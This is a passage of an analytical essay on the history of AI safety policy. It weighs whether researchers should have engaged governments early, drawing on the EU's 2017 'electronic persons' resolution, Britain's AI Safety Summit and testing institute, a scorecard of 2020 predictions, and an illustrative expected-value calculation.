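Early action had worked at least once, when the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies depended on them. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons cited that ban as a precedent. But the major powers wanted autonomous weapons far more than they had wanted blinding lasers. The campaign may still have helped persuade some of the hundred or so governments that now support binding rules. Those governments could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, but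 it would have less effect without the countries that make the most weapons.

### Electronic persons

The European Parliament was also early, and its best-known idea was a poor one. Its legal affairs committee set up a working group on robots in 2015 and had a draft by May 2016, according to the European Parliament's *European civil law rules in robotics*. Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, wrote the draft. The Independent's *EU to vote on declaring robots to be ‘electronic persons‘* reported that the draft passed easily in committee. On 16 February 2017 the full Parliament adopted the resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

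The proposal was milder than the headlines suggested. According to *Robots*, published by the international federation of Catholic doctors FIAMC, members of the European Parliament wanted the EU to consider a long-term legal status of "electronic persons" for only the most sophisticated autonomous robots. The status was meant to clarify who was responsible when a robot caused damage.

Earlier entry could easily have produced worse rules, such as one making robots legal persons. A company is already a legal person, so people can sue it, and it pays out of its own assets. If a delivery robot were a legal person, somebody it injured might have to sue the robot, which would own nothing except any fund or insurance set up for it. The manufacturer, which is in the best position to make the robot safer, might then pay less than it otherwise would. Experts in AI and law opposed legal personhood for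 robots in an open letter in 2018.

The European Parliament raised the subject before almost anyone else in the EU, but its most distinctive idea, legal status for machines, had no lasting effect on the AI Act. Parliament could only ask the Commission for a law. The Commission could refuse if it gave reasons, as the law firm Dentons explained at the time. When the Commission proposed an AI law in 2021, it put the duties on companies and gave machines no legal status.

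The European Parliament's 2017 proposal for electronic personhood supports the people who feared premature rules. The EU was lucky that this first version was only a request. If Parliament had been able to pass it, insurers and manufacturers would have organised themselves around it, and getting rid of it could have taken years.

But the same resolution contained sensible ideas, including compulsory insurance for driverless cars, a fund for victims, and a code of conduct under which designers would include "kill" switches and a human would keep final control. The AI Act included human oversight, which the expert group had also requested, so general requirements seem to have lasted better than inventive ones. Safety researchers who made general requests early would therefore have run less risk of doing lasting damage than Flynn and others feared.

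### Britain's head start

Britain is the most encouraging of the three cases. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had advised the prime minister's office by 2016, and Cambridge had its own centre for existential risk. In September 2021 the government acknowledged the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI in its national AI strategy. Two years later it hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and set up an institute to test advanced models.

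ChatGPT can't have prompted the passage in the 2021 strategy, which came out before ChatGPT did. Years of contact between academics and officials are a more plausible explanation, though nobody has shown who added the passage. The summit is harder to attribute to that contact, because by 2023 chatbots had alarmed many governments, and Britain also had an interest in AI because Google DeepMind is based in London.

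The British gains have also lasted fairly well at home. In a December 2024 review of safety policy around the world, Leicht called the UK an exception to a generally poor record, because the new Labour government seemed to be keeping most of its Conservative predecessor's commitments. Those commitments did not include a binding law, so Labour could keep them without fighting industry.

They fared worse abroad. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, contrasts the 2023 summit with a later one in the same series, held in Paris in early 2025. The hosts called it the AI Action Summit, and US vice president JD Vance told attendees, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Whittlestone suggests that changes of government, other urgent priorities and a stronger sense of competition may explain the shift. Safety researchers probably couldn't have prevented any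 of these by entering policy earlier.

Whittlestone, who advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends supporting policies that also serve governments' other goals, and preparing proposals for the next time interest rises. A government that cares mainly about innovation, for instance, can use measurements of AI's abilities to spot useful technology. Early networks also keep people close to government during quiet periods, so that somebody with a proposal is there when ministers start asking again.

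There is also evidence from Britain that a network isn't necessary. The campaign group ControlAI sent cold emails to members of both houses of Parliament. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that this led to 60 meetings, and that 20 of the politicians signed a statement on extinction risk. A third is a very good rate for strangers. But signing a statement commits a politician to little, and the group wrote after the Bletchley summit had made the subject respectable, so the same emails might well have gone unanswered in 2018.

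### How the predictions of 2020 turned out

In February 2020, Moës and Brown made four predictions that can now be compared with events. Most of the evidence comes from the EU, because Congress has passed no general AI law that could prove hard to change.

| Prediction | Verdict by December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First laws are hard to change | Mostly right | The EU's 2026 revision delayed the rules for high-risk systems but kept "intended purpose" at their centre. |
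| Safety wording, once in, is copied forward | Partly right so far | "Technical robustness and safety" went from the 2019 ethics guidelines into Parliament's 2023 text, but the passage on long-term risk shrank to a footnote within four months. |
| Latecomers lack access and arrive after the decisions | Mostly wrong | Mistral, founded in 2023, had the French government arguing its case that autumn, with the help of a former minister. |
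| Windows reopen only every five to ten years | Wrong in the EU | The EU approved a revision of the AI Act less than two years after the Act entered into force. |

The two predictions about texts did better than the two about access and timing. This changes the argument for early entry, because Moës and Brown thought safety advocates had to hurry before they lost the chance to influence policy. They didn't lose it, at least not for long. People who entered in 2023 helped write rules for the most capable models, and those rules may prove as hard to change as anything written in 2021.

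Early entry could still have been worthwhile. A good clause on general systems in the 2021 draft would have spared the negotiators two years of argument and probably left them more time for the details. But missing the first draft mattered less than the podcast suggested, partly because ChatGPT appeared before the law was finished. If OpenAI had released it in 2025, Moës and Brown would look much more prescient about access and timing.

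### An illustrative calculation

A rough formula shows which disagreements matter most:

Expected gain = (chance that a government writes a rule × change due to safety researchers' presence × share of the change that lasts × value of a full improvement) − (chance of a backlash × loss from a backlash)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there's a 90% chance of a rule, safety researchers' presence achieves 5% of the possible improvement, 30% of that change lasts, and a full improvement would be worth 100 units. The expected benefit is then 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 100 = 1.35 units. If there's also a 10% chance of a backlash that does 10 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit. The expected net gain is 0.35 units, so entering early would be barely worthwhile.

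| Assumptions | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.35 |
| 80% of the change lasts, instead of 30% | 2.6 |
| 20% chance of a backlash, instead of 10% | −0.65 |
| 20% chance of a rule, instead of 90% | −0.7 |

Small changes in these assumptions reverse the answer. If the other starting numbers stay the same, early entry does more harm than good once the chance of a backlash rises above 13.5%. People in 2018 could not have estimated that chance to within ten percentage points, so Flynn and Moës could disagree completely and both be reasonable.

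The evidence is much better for some of these inputs than for others. The chance of a rule was high in the EU and low in Congress, which is the clearest reason early entry made more sense in Brussels than in Washington. The share that lasts varies widely. The EU's bans on practices such as social scoring remain, whereas President Biden's executive order lasted less than 15 months.

There is less evidence about how much safety researchers' presence changes the rules. The expert group's discarded passage on long-term risk suggests a small effect, the British strategy perhaps a larger one, and the pandemic lobbying survey suggests that small groups with no direct stake usually achieve little. Evidence about backlash is mostly anecdotal, and the fight over California's SB 1047 fits more than one explanation.

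The value of a full improvement can't be estimated from any record of lobbying. Someone who thinks AI could well kill everyone might put it at 1,000 units, which raises the expected gain to 12.5 if nothing else changes. But that person should also worry more about a backlash that delays good rules. If the loss from a backlash rises tenfold too, the expected gain is only 3.5.

The formula also treats what researchers ask for as fixed, but a bolder request could achieve more and provoke more opposition. Asking for licences in 2018 would have raised both numbers, whereas asking for incident reports would probably have kept both low.

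### Later judgements on timing

Experienced people still disagree about whether waiting was a mistake. *Shift resources to advocacy now*, a 2025 post from someone at the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argues that neither delay nor more academic research would significantly improve the odds of good rules. The post estimates that the US has three AI governance researchers for every advocate and calls this ratio backwards.

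The post argues in part that any serious bill will meet opposition, whenever it is introduced. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists between them, so nobody could have avoided their opposition to a safety law by timing it well. The post also argues that people learn advocacy by doing it, just as pediatricians learn their job by treating children rather than by writing journal articles. It rejects waiting until the technology stabilizes, because AI is changing faster each year and rules will get harder to future-proof.

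The post also calculates that if regulation has a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, and each life is worth $1 million, the expected benefit is 0.001 × 1 billion × $1 million = $1 trillion. It compares this with compliance costs, which it puts at about $1 billion a year for the whole industry. The weak point is the 0.1%, which nobody has measured. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a badly designed rule makes a catastrophe more likely, which was Open Philanthropy's main worry.

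These arguments are about 2025 and apply only partly to 2018. The post accepts that radical uncertainty is appropriate "at the very beginning of a field", which fairly describes AI governance when Flynn was writing. The argument about practice applies to both years, because people who had spent 2018 to 2022 losing small arguments in Brussels and Washington would have been much better advocates by the time ChatGPT appeared. The post also asks for money for advocacy groups, which is a reason to be somewhat skeptical of its confident claims about what that money can achieve.

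Leicht comes close to the opposite view. Safety rules are unpopular because they impose paperwork and reporting duties immediately, while their benefit is preventing disasters that may never happen. Leicht expects that many routes to very dangerous AI will produce medium-sized harms first, and these would have raised concern without any campaign. Advocates could then have entered later with better evidence and fewer enemies.

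Leicht concedes that this argument is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous suddenly and without warning. Concern alone is also not enough to pass a law, as the Senate's stalled talks in 2026 showed.

*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same prediction as Leicht, that society will react to AI's dangers by itself, but draws a different conclusion. It argues that if substantial regulation is likely by default, safety-minded people should spend less effort on making it happen and more on making it thoughtful and well targeted. This is a reason to take part early but ask for little. The argument fits the EU better than the US, where substantial regulation did not arrive by default.

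Clark's doubts come from having made confident early claims himself. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse, and many people took this for a marketing trick or an insult to academic norms. Clark suspects that the caution backfired, because other groups built and released similar models partly to prove OpenAI wrong. All the misuses OpenAI had listed eventually happened, but mostly with much better systems, later than it expected and with less serious effects by 2024. OpenAI had not foreseen that people would fill the internet with low-grade text to make money, which Clark considers probably the most disruptive use.

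From this he concludes that people who understand a technology can often predict what will go wrong, but are bad at predicting when and how severely. He therefore prefers a few policies that would be good in any future to a set designed for one particular future. He is also wary of licensing because governments rarely give up powers once they have them, which is why he calls policy "a ratchet". The quick repeal of Biden's reporting rule does not fit this pattern well.

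Clark's employer would have to comply with many of the rules he doubts, which is a reason to treat his conclusions with some caution. He also admitted in June 2024 that significant regulation might be necessary if AI kept improving as he and his colleagues expected. AI has improved enormously since then, so the admission matters more now.

Clark is still confident about one request from 2019, that governments measure what AI systems can do. Leicht considers the safety institutes the main success of the period. *Radical Optionality*, a 2026 essay, argues that governments should avoid overregulating now while building the capacity to regulate competently later. A small government office for testing AI models in 2019 would have been consistent with all three views, and most of the researchers who thought it was too early for rules could have supported it too.

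Britain and the US set up government institutes to test AI models only in 2023. Founding one four years sooner is probably the most valuable thing earlier entry could realistically have achieved, because its staff would have had some practice by the time officials urgently needed advice about ChatGPT. The institute could not have stopped a company from releasing anything. It might also have struggled to keep its funding, since it would have spent its first year testing models like GPT-2 and finding very little to worry about.
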